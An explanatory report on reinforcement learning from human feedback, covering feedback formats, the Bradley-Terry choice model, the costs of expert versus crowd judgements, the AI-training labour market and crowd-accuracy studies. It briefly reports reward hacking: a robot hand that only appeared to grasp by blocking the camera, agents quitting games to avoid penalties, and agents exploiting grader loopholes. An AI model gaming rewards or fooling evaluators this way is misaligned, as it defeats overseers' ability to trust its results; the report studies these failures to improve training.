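# Expert and non-expert human feedback for training AI agents: costs, pooling methods and quality

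## How people's judgements train an AI agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of three parts of the later training of language models, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Judgements from people who know a task well are expensive and hard to get. A developer can buy a few of these, or collect many more from less skilled people and combine them. How much quality the cheaper option loses depends largely on what kind of mistakes the less skilled people make.

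An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as a program playing an Atari game, a simulated robot learning to walk, or a language model working through a task. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called the *reward* after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

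An Atari game's score can serve as a reward, but a household robot has no equivalent. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the running example of a robot that has to put objects where its particular owners want them and avoid behaviour they dislike, neither of which any sensor measures. They remark that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Replacing the true goal with a rough formula is risky because training raises whatever the formula measures. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect examples of this, including agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

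### Forms of feedback

The most direct way for a trainer to give feedback is to watch one action and mark it right or wrong. The Advise algorithm, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on, accumulates these marks for each action in each situation. It turns them into probabilities for choosing each action, then multiplies those by the probabilities from the agent's own reinforcement learning, so the feedback acts directly on the policy. The calculation needs one number about the trainer, the consistency level C, the probability that a mark is correct. Marking takes little time but requires considerable knowledge, because whether an action is good often depends on what happens later. The trainer also has to apply the same standard across hundreds of marks with nothing to compare against. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning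 Tasks* (2019) notes that people find it hard to tell whether a single action is good for simulated robots with many joints and non-human bodies.

A *comparison* requires less of the trainer, who sees two behaviours, or two answers to the same question, and states which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to large neural networks, used comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The underlying intuition, according to Lambert, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. If both answers are wrong, the trainer picks the less wrong one.

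A choice between two answers carries little information. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the reply to A or B before training. A trainer can provide more information in one sitting by ranking several answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap so much that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned this way, it averaged the pairs from each prompt so that they counted as one group.

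In a *demonstration*, the trainer does the task, and the agent copies it or an algorithm infers the reward the trainer seemed to be pursuing. The trainer must therefore be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent trained this way struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. They also report Ghosal and colleagues' finding that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons when the person is highly reliable, but comparisons are the better choice when the person is less reliable. This finding is relevant to choosing between experts and non-experts.

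With a *written marking scheme*, or rubric, people do their work before any answers are marked. Someone lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and gives each item a weight, with negative weights for faults. An AI model then checks every new answer against each item, yes or no, and the weighted results make up the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this procedure formally. Writing a rubric takes an expert who knows the subject well enough to say in advance what matters, but it is done once per question rather than once per answer. In *Autorubric* (2026), the training material was 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, all curated by experts, and the AI checking for 50 training steps cost about $12. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed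 unmet. Rubrics written by people are scarce, though. For medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used AI models to write them from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items per question.

People can also correct an agent, stop it, or tell it in a sentence what it did wrong. But comparisons have become so common that many people use the term for learning from human feedback to mean learning from comparisons, as Metz and colleagues observe. Metz and colleagues think comparisons alone convey too little of what people know.

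### From one comparison to a changed policy

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips, a movement that people can judge easily even though it is awkward to specify.

The robot starts by moving at random. The program cuts two clips from its recorded movements, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to the trainer. Suppose that in clip A the robot tips backwards and in clip B it hops on the spot. The trainer picks A, and the program stores both clips and the choice. (The trainer could also have called the clips equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the program would have dropped the pair.)

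The choice is then used to train the *reward model*, a neural network that takes what the robot observed and did at one instant and returns a number. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers. Suppose the current scores are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The model uses the gap between them to predict a 40% chance that a trainer will prefer A, and this trainer did prefer A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, here −ln 0.40, or 0.91. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty, which raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores became 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the prediction for A would be 55% and the penalty 0.60. The same weights score every moment, so the change also tends to raise the scores of other moments that look like tipping backwards, including ones no trainer has seen.

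An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward. The robot tips backwards more often, so later clips show fuller rotations for the trainer to judge. The robot learned the flip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

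The researchers judged the backflips themselves. For most of the standard robot and game tasks, Christiano and colleagues used contractors, who were given a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per comparison. Alternating between judging and training mattered. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start, in a test with simulated trainers, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to very long rallies.

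When the agent is a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score, and the penalty is the same.

### The choice model

The step from a gap in scores to a probability comes from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and close kin to the Elo ratings of chess players. With a term for the trainer's reliability it reads:

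P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the true reward of each option, and β, the *rationality* of the trainer, is a number saying how sharply the trainer's choices follow true differences in quality. Take a reward gap of 1 in A's favour. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 and the trainer picks A half the time, a coin flip. At β = 1 the result is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. At β = 5 it is 1/(1 + 0.0067), or 99.3%. Other gaps give other figures:

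| Chance of choosing the better option | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| β = 5 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

So β differs from accuracy, which also depends on how close the two options are. A trainer with β = 1 looks nearly useless on close pairs and very good on easy ones. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, 2023) think this link between difficulty and error is probably why the model works as well as it does, although the model leaves out much of how people decide.

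The formula uses β and the reward gap only as a product, so doubling every gap and halving β changes no prediction. Developers therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a trainer was careful but had close pairs or was careless but had easy ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires some items whose reward the developer already knows. Developers usually skip this estimation and set β to 1.

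Under the formula, the chance of an error also falls towards zero as the gap grows, but real people still misclick or look away even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the trainer answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the chance of a correct choice at 95%.

Some noise in people's judgements is useful. If trainers err more often when two options are close in quality, a reward model can learn roughly how far apart the options are, whereas error-free judgements would reveal only their order.

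### Random, shared and adversarial error

*Random error* has no consistent direction. It includes lapses of attention and guesses between two nearly equal clips. A different trainer would probably not make the same error on the same item, so collecting more judgements tends to average it out. The choice model accounts only for random error.

*Shared error* is a mistake that many trainers make on the same item. OpenAI's researchers encountered this when they trained a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Everyone watching through that camera can be fooled in the same way, so pooling a thousand votes would still give the wrong answer, with high apparent confidence. The researchers helped trainers judge depth by adding thick white lines to the picture.

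People make similar mistakes when they judge text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a trainer may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds that trainers can be swayed by flattery and give too much weight to an answer's opening words. The fitting procedure doesn't separate these mistakes from sound judgements. It treats a steady preference for long answers as evidence about R, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

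An *adversarial trainer* systematically gives the opposite of the correct answer, whether out of malice or because they misread the instructions and pick the worse clip every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports experiments with simulated trainers who gave right-or-wrong marks on a small Pac-Man game. A trainer who was always wrong helped as much as one who was always right, provided the algorithm had estimated the trainer's consistency level. The least useful trainers were those who were right about 50% of the time. When the researchers instead fixed the level at 0.8 for everyone, performance suffered badly. For comparisons, an adversarial trainer would have a negative β, but the standard definition doesn't allow values below zero, so an ordinary reward model learns from reversed answers as if they were correct.

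Trainers can disagree without either being wrong, because two reasonable people can want different things from an answer. Freedman and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that all trainers share one underlying set of values and differ only in how reliably they report it. Describing a trainer as accurate requires some assumption of this kind, because without one there may be no correct choice.

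### Experts, non-experts and the single-trainer assumption

An expert is a trainer with tested skill in the task being judged, and a non-expert is a trainer without that skill, whatever their degree or job title. The contractors in the 2017 experiments were new to the simulated robots but could still see whether one was standing upright, and a surgeon would have had no obvious advantage over them. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulated problems, an agent has to recommend research papers and can consult three professors who differ widely in skill, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. When two kinds of paper differ in relevance by 3 points, the first professor guesses, the second is right 51% of the time, and the third is practically never wrong.

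Freedman and colleagues write that almost all deployed systems treat feedback as if it came from one person with a fixed level of noise, when it actually comes from a large and varied pool of people. They name three well-known language-model projects that made this assumption even though their annotators and researchers disagreed with one another 23% to 37% of the time.

Using a single β for a pool of careful and careless raters can distort the learned rewards. Suppose half the pool has β = 5 and the other half clicks at random. The pool picks the better option about 75% of the time whether the true gap is 1 or 3, because the careful half is already almost perfect at a gap of 1 and the other half never improves. No single β fits both results. The value that matches the first, about 1.08, predicts 96% for the second. A reward model that sets β to 1 and fits each kind of pair separately would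 estimate the gaps as 1.08 and 1.10, so tripling the true gap would barely change the estimated difference in reward.

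## What expert feedback costs and why it is scarce

A developer with a large enough budget could avoid mixing careful and careless raters by hiring only people with tested skill. Hourly wages are a misleading guide to what this would cost, because a rater's pay is only part of the cost of each judgement good enough to train on.

### The price of one usable judgement

The calculation starts with the trainer's hourly pay, w, and the minutes each judgement takes, t. A second person often checks the work, earning w₂ an hour and spending an average of t₂ minutes per judgement. Recruiting, testing and instructing a trainer costs R, spread over the N judgements that the trainer completes before leaving. Reviewers reject a share q of the work, which somebody still has to pay for. Finally, the supplier, a company that recruits trainers and sells their output, keeps a share m of what the developer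 pays. Together:

price = ((w × t + w₂ × t₂) / 60 + R / N) / ((1 − q) × (1 − m))

Mercor, a San Francisco supplier that specialises in professionals, publishes pay ranges for applicants in *AI Trainer Salary*. In early 2026, the ranges were $12 to $25 an hour for entry-level tasks such as rating everyday chatbot answers, and $75 to $200 for work that requires an advanced degree or long practice. The example below uses $20 and $140, and also takes its margin from Mercor. The company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of financial documents that the news site The Information saw.

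The remaining values are assumptions. The non-expert takes 3 minutes to compare two answers about planning a holiday, and a colleague on the same pay repeats one in ten of these comparisons. The expert, a physician, takes 15 minutes to compare two answers about drug interactions, and a second physician spends 7.5 minutes checking each comparison.

| | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's pay per judgement | $1.00 | $35.00 |
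| Second review | $0.10 | $17.50 |
| Recruitment | $0.05 ($50 over 1,000 judgements) | $2.50 ($500 over 200 judgements) |
| Cost before rejections | $1.15 | $55.00 |
| Share rejected | 20% | 10% |
| Cost per accepted judgement | $1.44 | $61.11 |
| Price with the supplier's third | $2.16 | $91.67 |

The physician earns seven times as much per hour, but the physician's judgement costs more than 42 times as much. Most of the extra gap arises because the harder question takes five times as long. Full review widens the gap further, and the lower rejection rate narrows it a little. The supplier's margin raises both prices by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio.

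The expert price depends heavily on the time assumption. If the physician needed only 6 minutes, the price would fall to about $39, or 18 times the non-expert's. Recruitment is a negligible cost in the table only because it is spread over the physician's 200 judgements. If the project ended after 20, the expert price would rise to $129.

The 42-fold gap compares two people doing different work, though. A developer who wants to replace the physician has to give non-experts the drug question, which they probably will not finish in 3 minutes. If they also take 15 minutes, each of their judgements costs $10.41, so a developer pooling judgements on specialist material could buy fewer than nine for the price of one from an expert. On these figures, the much cheaper judgements are available only for easy questions.

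Prices could also rise without trainers earning any more. According to 茄子's summary, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. A 56% margin would raise the price of the physician's judgement in the table to $139. But Mercor expects some of the margin increase to come from a change in its mix of business, so its markup on labour may grow less.

### Pay in late 2026

The broadest collection of current rates is *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from the public listings of the platforms it tracks. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The median was $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI, a large supplier, advertised a median of $300 an hour to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24.

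| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of this spread is due to geography. When the site includes jobs that aren't open to US residents, the gap in law, medicine and finance grows from 12.5-fold to 25-fold, partly because the highest-paying and lowest-paying platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The platforms may require quite different levels of skill for jobs listed under the same heading.

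These are advertised rates, and a job board has an interest in making the work look attractive. A listing at $300 counts the same whether it leads to a thousand hours of work or none. News reports from the past year or so give somewhat lower figures for Mercor. Fortune (2026) found listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarises Bloomberg's reporting from November 2025, which put Mercor's range at $20 to $185 an hour and said Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners. Mercor's general advertisement, *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140.

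The best single figure for what experts were actually paid is probably Mercor's average of more than $85 an hour, which Sacra, an investment-research firm, reports in its profile *Mercor* from earlier company disclosures. Having "expert" in a job title does not guarantee that level of pay. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs* gave a US average of $40.50 an hour in June 2026, with most workers earning between about $29 and $48, which Mercor would class as mid-level pay.

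Rates also change from one project to the next. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 trainers for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine (carried in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). One of them, Katya, started a Mercor project that stopped after two days. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less, even though she also had to find questions the model got wrong. Some trainers worked past the time limit with the clock off, so they earned less per hour than the stated rate and the developer's records understated how long the work took.

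### Why agents cost more to judge

A five-second comparison of two robot clips, like those Christiano and colleagues collected, costs less than three cents at $20 an hour. A trainer can judge a falling robot from a short clip alone.

An agent that prepares a company's quarterly accounts might take 60 actions, such as opening files, copying figures and correcting its own formulas. An accountant judging its work has to know what the agent could see at each step, whether its action made sense then, and whether a wrong total at the end came from a wrong cell near the start. If checking each action takes 30 seconds, comparing two such runs takes an hour. With the other values for the expert unchanged, the formula gives $354 for one usable comparison, almost four times the price of the physician's.

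Agents' runs are getting much longer. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, projects in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that an agent's transcript for a single task will soon average around half a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 375,000 words. An expert reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to read one transcript, which would cost $3,500 at $140 an hour.

Nobody is likely to buy many judgements at that price. To save time, the expert can skim or look only at the final product, but then the judgement no longer shows which actions were good. An agent that faked its result may also be rewarded, as happened with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

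### Buying tasks instead of judgements

Developers increasingly pay experts to write tasks and a way to grade them, so that a program can score every attempt. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, drew on calls and messages with 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build such tasks. They use "task" to mean an instruction and a grader, which might be a set of software tests or an AI model applying a marking scheme. The agent attempts the task inside an *environment*, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program.

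Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks could reach $20,000, but rarely. The environment costs extra. SemiAnalysis reported about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, it would add $100 to the cost of each at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

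The range of $200 to $2,000 is credible because an estimate based on wages, which doesn't rely on anything the task sellers said, gives similar numbers. A retail specialist whom Dzieza interviewed wrote tasks meant to defeat a model, and the time allowed for each fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. At the average of $85 an hour, pay per task fell from $680 to about $298. If the supplier keeps a third of the price, the developer pays $1,020 and $446 respectively, not counting review or rejected work. The specialist's own rate may have differed from the average.

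A $1,000 task can cost less per mark than a $92 judgement because the developer can use the task many times. Mechanize assumes that the agent attempts each task 64 times in a training run and that the developer uses the task in five runs. Over those 320 attempts, a $1,000 task costs $3.13 per mark, close to the cost of the non-expert's holiday comparison, not counting the environment or the computing needed for marking. Marking schemes save money in the same way when AI raters apply them to new answers.

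### Labour against computing

Mechanize uses the same 320 attempts to argue that developers should buy better tasks. If each attempt uses half a million tokens at $15 per million, a run of 64 attempts costs $480 and five runs cost $2,400. A developer who saved a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task would then waste far more on computing.

The argument depends heavily on its inputs, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in it because it sells expensive tasks. The run length of half a million tokens is extrapolated from rapid growth, and $15 per million tokens appears to be a customer's price, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model. With runs of 100,000 tokens, the lifetime figure falls to $480. If tokens also cost only $3 per million, it falls to $96, and a $1,000 task would cost about ten times as much as the computing spent on it. Mechanize's conclusion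 is therefore stronger for long runs than for short ones, where the expert's time is the larger expense.

There is a similar disagreement about whole budgets. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the major data-labelling companies' combined estimated revenue for 2024 with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue was 3.1 times as large.

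That comparison sets labelling revenue from all customers, including for abandoned experiments and models still in development, against the computing cost of only the final training runs of particular released models. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, the computing figure leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026 alone. In *A Stargate for Data*, the commentator willdepue estimates that all outside data suppliers together sell roughly $7 billion a year. On those figures, OpenAI would spend more than twice as much on research and development computing as the whole industry spends on bought data, although the data total omits work that developers do in-house.

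Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor. The total market can't have grown that much. They describe Mercor's annualised revenue as growing from $1 million to $100 million, an increase far smaller than the $870 million or so that Scale AI, an older supplier, took in during 2024. The 88-fold figure may be an average of individual companies' growth rates.

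Zhu and Kang's two case studies are more useful because they concern particular models. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training items. At an assumed $100 per item, human labelling would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a small project that trained a model to write database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 items, which they value at about $60,000, 167 times the computing cost.

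Nobody has established that these developers paid $100 per item. That price is plausible for specialist work, since it is close to the physician's price in the example above, but many mathematics and coding problems are available online with answers. Break-even prices avoid this assumption. Labour costs more than computing once an item costs over $3.57 for MiniMax-M1, or over 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. A non-expert judgement at $2.16 exceeds the SkyRL-SQL threshold, and an expert judgement far exceeds both. Labour will therefore probably be the main expense for a small team that adapts an existing model and buys new judgements. The largest developers spend more on computing because their experiments use so much of it.

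Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, report a far higher ratio, but for a different kind of data. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch. Even at $3.85 an hour, the writing would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models. At $20 an hour, the estimate would be about five times as high. Developers never paid these sums, because they took most of the text from books, websites and other existing sources. The paper is an argument about what writers deserve, and it concerns the text used to train models before anyone gives them feedback. Still, it helps explain why feedback feels expensive to developers, since feedback is one of the first kinds of training data they have had to commission.

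### The market for experts

Spending has grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Sacra estimates that by the end of October the company's sales were running at $3 billion a year. Both amounts include contractors' pay, which Sacra puts at 60% to 70% of sales, so Mercor keeps about $1 billion of the $3 billion before its other costs.

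SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI had more than $1 billion in annual revenue by mid-2025. willdepue estimated the whole market at $7 billion when rumours put Mercor at $2 billion, so the total is probably higher now. willdepue also expects AI developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, a forecast that assumes model training will continue to require new human data at a growing rate.

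In November 2026 investors valued Mercor at $20 billion. Announcing the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Foody (2026) wrote that the company had more than five million experts in its network and described them as "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Most of them can't be earning much. If contractors receive 65% of $3 billion a year, five million people would average $390 each, less than five hours' work at $85 an hour.

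The number of registered experts overstates how many hours of judgement they provide, because far fewer are active and those who are seem to work few hours. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Sacra reports that Mercor pays out more than $2 million a day, which is about $467 per active person per week, or five and a half hours of work at the average rate. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different months, but it fits Mercor's statement that most AI trainers work part-time.

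### Scarcity beyond price

Suppliers disagree about whether experts are hard to find. Mercor tells applicants that high pay reflects a "genuine supply constraint", because most workers cannot assess the outputs. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. Both can be right, because many people have the relevant degree but far fewer have shown that they can judge a particular task reliably. Mercor asks applicants in its expert category for credentials or years in a field, which are easier to check than skill.

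Even fewer experts are suited to building tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted people who knew the profession, were good at instructing AI models and understood how customers would use the product. They also wanted tasks that current models usually fail. These become harder to invent as models improve, so a specialist who was useful last year may now struggle to write tasks that are difficult enough.

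Experts' other work also limits supply. A surgeon with a full schedule gives up paid operations or free evenings to judge chatbot answers. Dzieza found that many trainers had lost work or could not find enough, some because of AI. US hiring was at its lowest in decades outside the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and the job site Handshake had 16% fewer postings than a year earlier. A weak job market gives suppliers more applicants, but they come from professions where work is short, which may not be the ones a developer needs. There are also more buyers. Foody wants to sell to ordinary companies in all of the more than 800 US occupations, and late in November The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor was seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

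Trainers for rare languages can be scarce even when pay is low. Bilingual experts had the lowest rate that Fortune reported from Mercor's listings, but pay for language work may follow wages in the countries where speakers live. Finding someone who also has expertise in another field is harder. A developer who wants to check medical advice in a language with few speakers needs someone who knows both medicine and the language, a second such person to review the work, and a third if the first two disagree. If only two such people exist and they disagree, raising the pay does little, and the developer has no independent way to tell who is right.

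Confidentiality keeps some of the most relevant knowledge from AI developers. Sacra notes that investment banks, consulting firms and law firms are unlikely to give developers records of how they work, since the developers could use them to automate the business. Mercor instead hires former employees, who bring their skills but not the firm's files, so the experts have to invent the files. Dzieza describes teams of professionals who played the staff of a fictional company, in one case a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produced a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts. One participant recalled 16-hour days. Another team could begin writing tasks set in that company only after this work was done.

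Developers also keep information from trainers. According to Dzieza, managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and contracts forbid trainers to discuss the work even with colleagues. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a model will advise other lawyers or the public has to guess how much explanation a good answer needs. Barber and Denain report that developers hire their own experts rather than use suppliers partly to keep their training plans secret. This splits the available experts among teams that can't share what they learn.

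### Errors in expert-made data

Paying expert rates does not guarantee correct material. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about graders that an agent could satisfy without doing the task, for instance by finding a later version of the software with the bug already fixed. One founder said that closing such loopholes took many rounds of revision. Graders can also be too crude to catch a badly designed program that passes every test. One researcher complained that many of the replica websites used as environments were too buggy to be useful. Barber and Denain give no error rates, so it is unclear how common these faults are.

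A faulty grader does more damage on difficult tasks. Several interviewees wanted the agent to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, because it learns by comparing successes with failures. Suppose it solves a task 2% of the time and exploits a loophole in the grader another 2% of the time. The grader is wrong about only one attempt in fifty, but half of the attempts it rewards exploit the loophole. On an easy task with a 50% success rate, the same loophole would account for about 4% of the rewards. Because the same grader marks all 320 attempts, its mistake is a shared error, and further attempts only repeat it.

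If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be too hard for the current model, or its author may have made it impossible. One founder's remedy is to have another person solve the task without seeing the answer. For a five-hour task, this adds $425 in pay at the average rate of $85 an hour, and it requires a second expert to be available.

Some experts use chatbots for part of their work. The retail specialist whose time limit fell to three and a half hours began asking chatbots how to make her tasks harder for chatbots to solve, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Suppliers forbid this because they sell verified human knowledge. If several trainers use the same few chatbots, their tasks may also share the same gaps and mistakes, and a second reviewer who uses one of those chatbots is likely to miss them.

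## What non-experts judge well and what misleads them

Paying for an expert's judgement is worthwhile only when a cheaper person would judge worse. A handful of untrained people can match a specialist on some tasks, but on others a clever outsider does only slightly better than chance, even after half an hour with a search engine.

### Labelling language

Much of the optimism about cheap judgements goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). They took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous people do small tasks for small payments. Ten workers answered each item, and all 21,690 answers cost $25.82.

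| Task | Items | Ten workers pooled | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | correlation of 0.952 with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | experts agree 91% to 96% of the time |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | none |
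| Pick the right sense of "president" | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

(A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

A single worker was clearly worse than an expert at rating emotions, with a correlation of 0.43, and Snow and colleagues had to average four workers' ratings to match one expert. The number needed varied a lot by emotion, with two workers enough for anger and nine for surprise, while even ten were not enough for fear. When workers labeled the meaning of "president" in sentences, their pooled answer differed from the experts' only once. That sentence was about the Egyptian president, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct meaning, while the experts' label said he ran a company.

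Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural, and ordinary readers already have most of the skills needed for them. Later results on language are less favorable to non-experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures how well crowd workers and AI models reproduce the labels that human coders gave to texts in 14 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd averaged 0.199 and the AI models 0.329. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, so the labels may have been hard for anyone to reproduce.

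People who call themselves experts may be no more accurate than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Among native English speakers from a crowd platform, self-described experts in the language were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%, so paying extra for the self-described experts would not have improved accuracy. Local students, who spoke English as a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the platform's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

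### Medical images

Some crowds are surprisingly good at reading medical scans, a task that seems to need specialists. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used a phone app in which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Players watched six-second ultrasound clips and said whether they showed no B-lines (bright streaks that indicate congestion in the lungs), separate B-lines, or merged B-lines. Over eight days, 426 people gave 99,238 opinions for $1,100 in prizes, or about a cent per opinion. Six ultrasound specialists labelled the same 198 test clips, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

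| Correct answer | Clips | Average specialist | Pooled crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of clips. A person who called every clip normal would have scored 70%. The crowd got only one normal clip wrong but missed half of the separate B-lines, the subtlest finding. There were only 36 such clips, so the crowd's deficit on them could be chance. If the three classes counted equally, the crowd would score 76.1% and the average specialist 78.2%. That comparison slightly favors the specialists, because each specialist's own vote helped set the correct answer. When Duggan and colleagues compared each specialist with only the other five, the crowd came out ahead, even with the classes weighted equally.

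The crowd was also unusual. The app showed players the right answer after each practice clip, and an opinion counted only if the player had been right on at least 80% of recent clips with known answers. Only 114 people met that standard, and 53% of them had some medical experience. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used the same app for 248 pictures of skin lesions. Of the 190 players who stated their occupation, half were physicians or medical students, so the "untrained crowd" was closer to a group of junior colleagues than to the general public.

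Kentley and colleagues also found that experts and the crowd struggled with much the same features. Both groups agreed well on whether a lesion showed blood vessels and much less well on whether it showed small dots, so an expert's label for dots isn't a very reliable standard for judging a non-expert's.

In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested people much closer to true novices. They asked 400 Mechanical Turk workers to spot blast cells, immature white blood cells whose presence can indicate leukaemia, and analysed the answers of 360. Each worker studied 64 labelled examples, practised on 24 more with feedback, and then gave the probability that each new image showed a blast cell. Individually, the workers were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging about 74 judgements per image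 raised accuracy to 81.6%.

The novices were overconfident. When they were 100% sure they saw a blast cell, they were right 68% of the time. Epping and colleagues used each worker's answers on 20 images with known labels to correct that person's overconfidence. The correction barely changed individual accuracy but raised pooled accuracy to 85.1%, because confident but inaccurate workers had less influence on the average.

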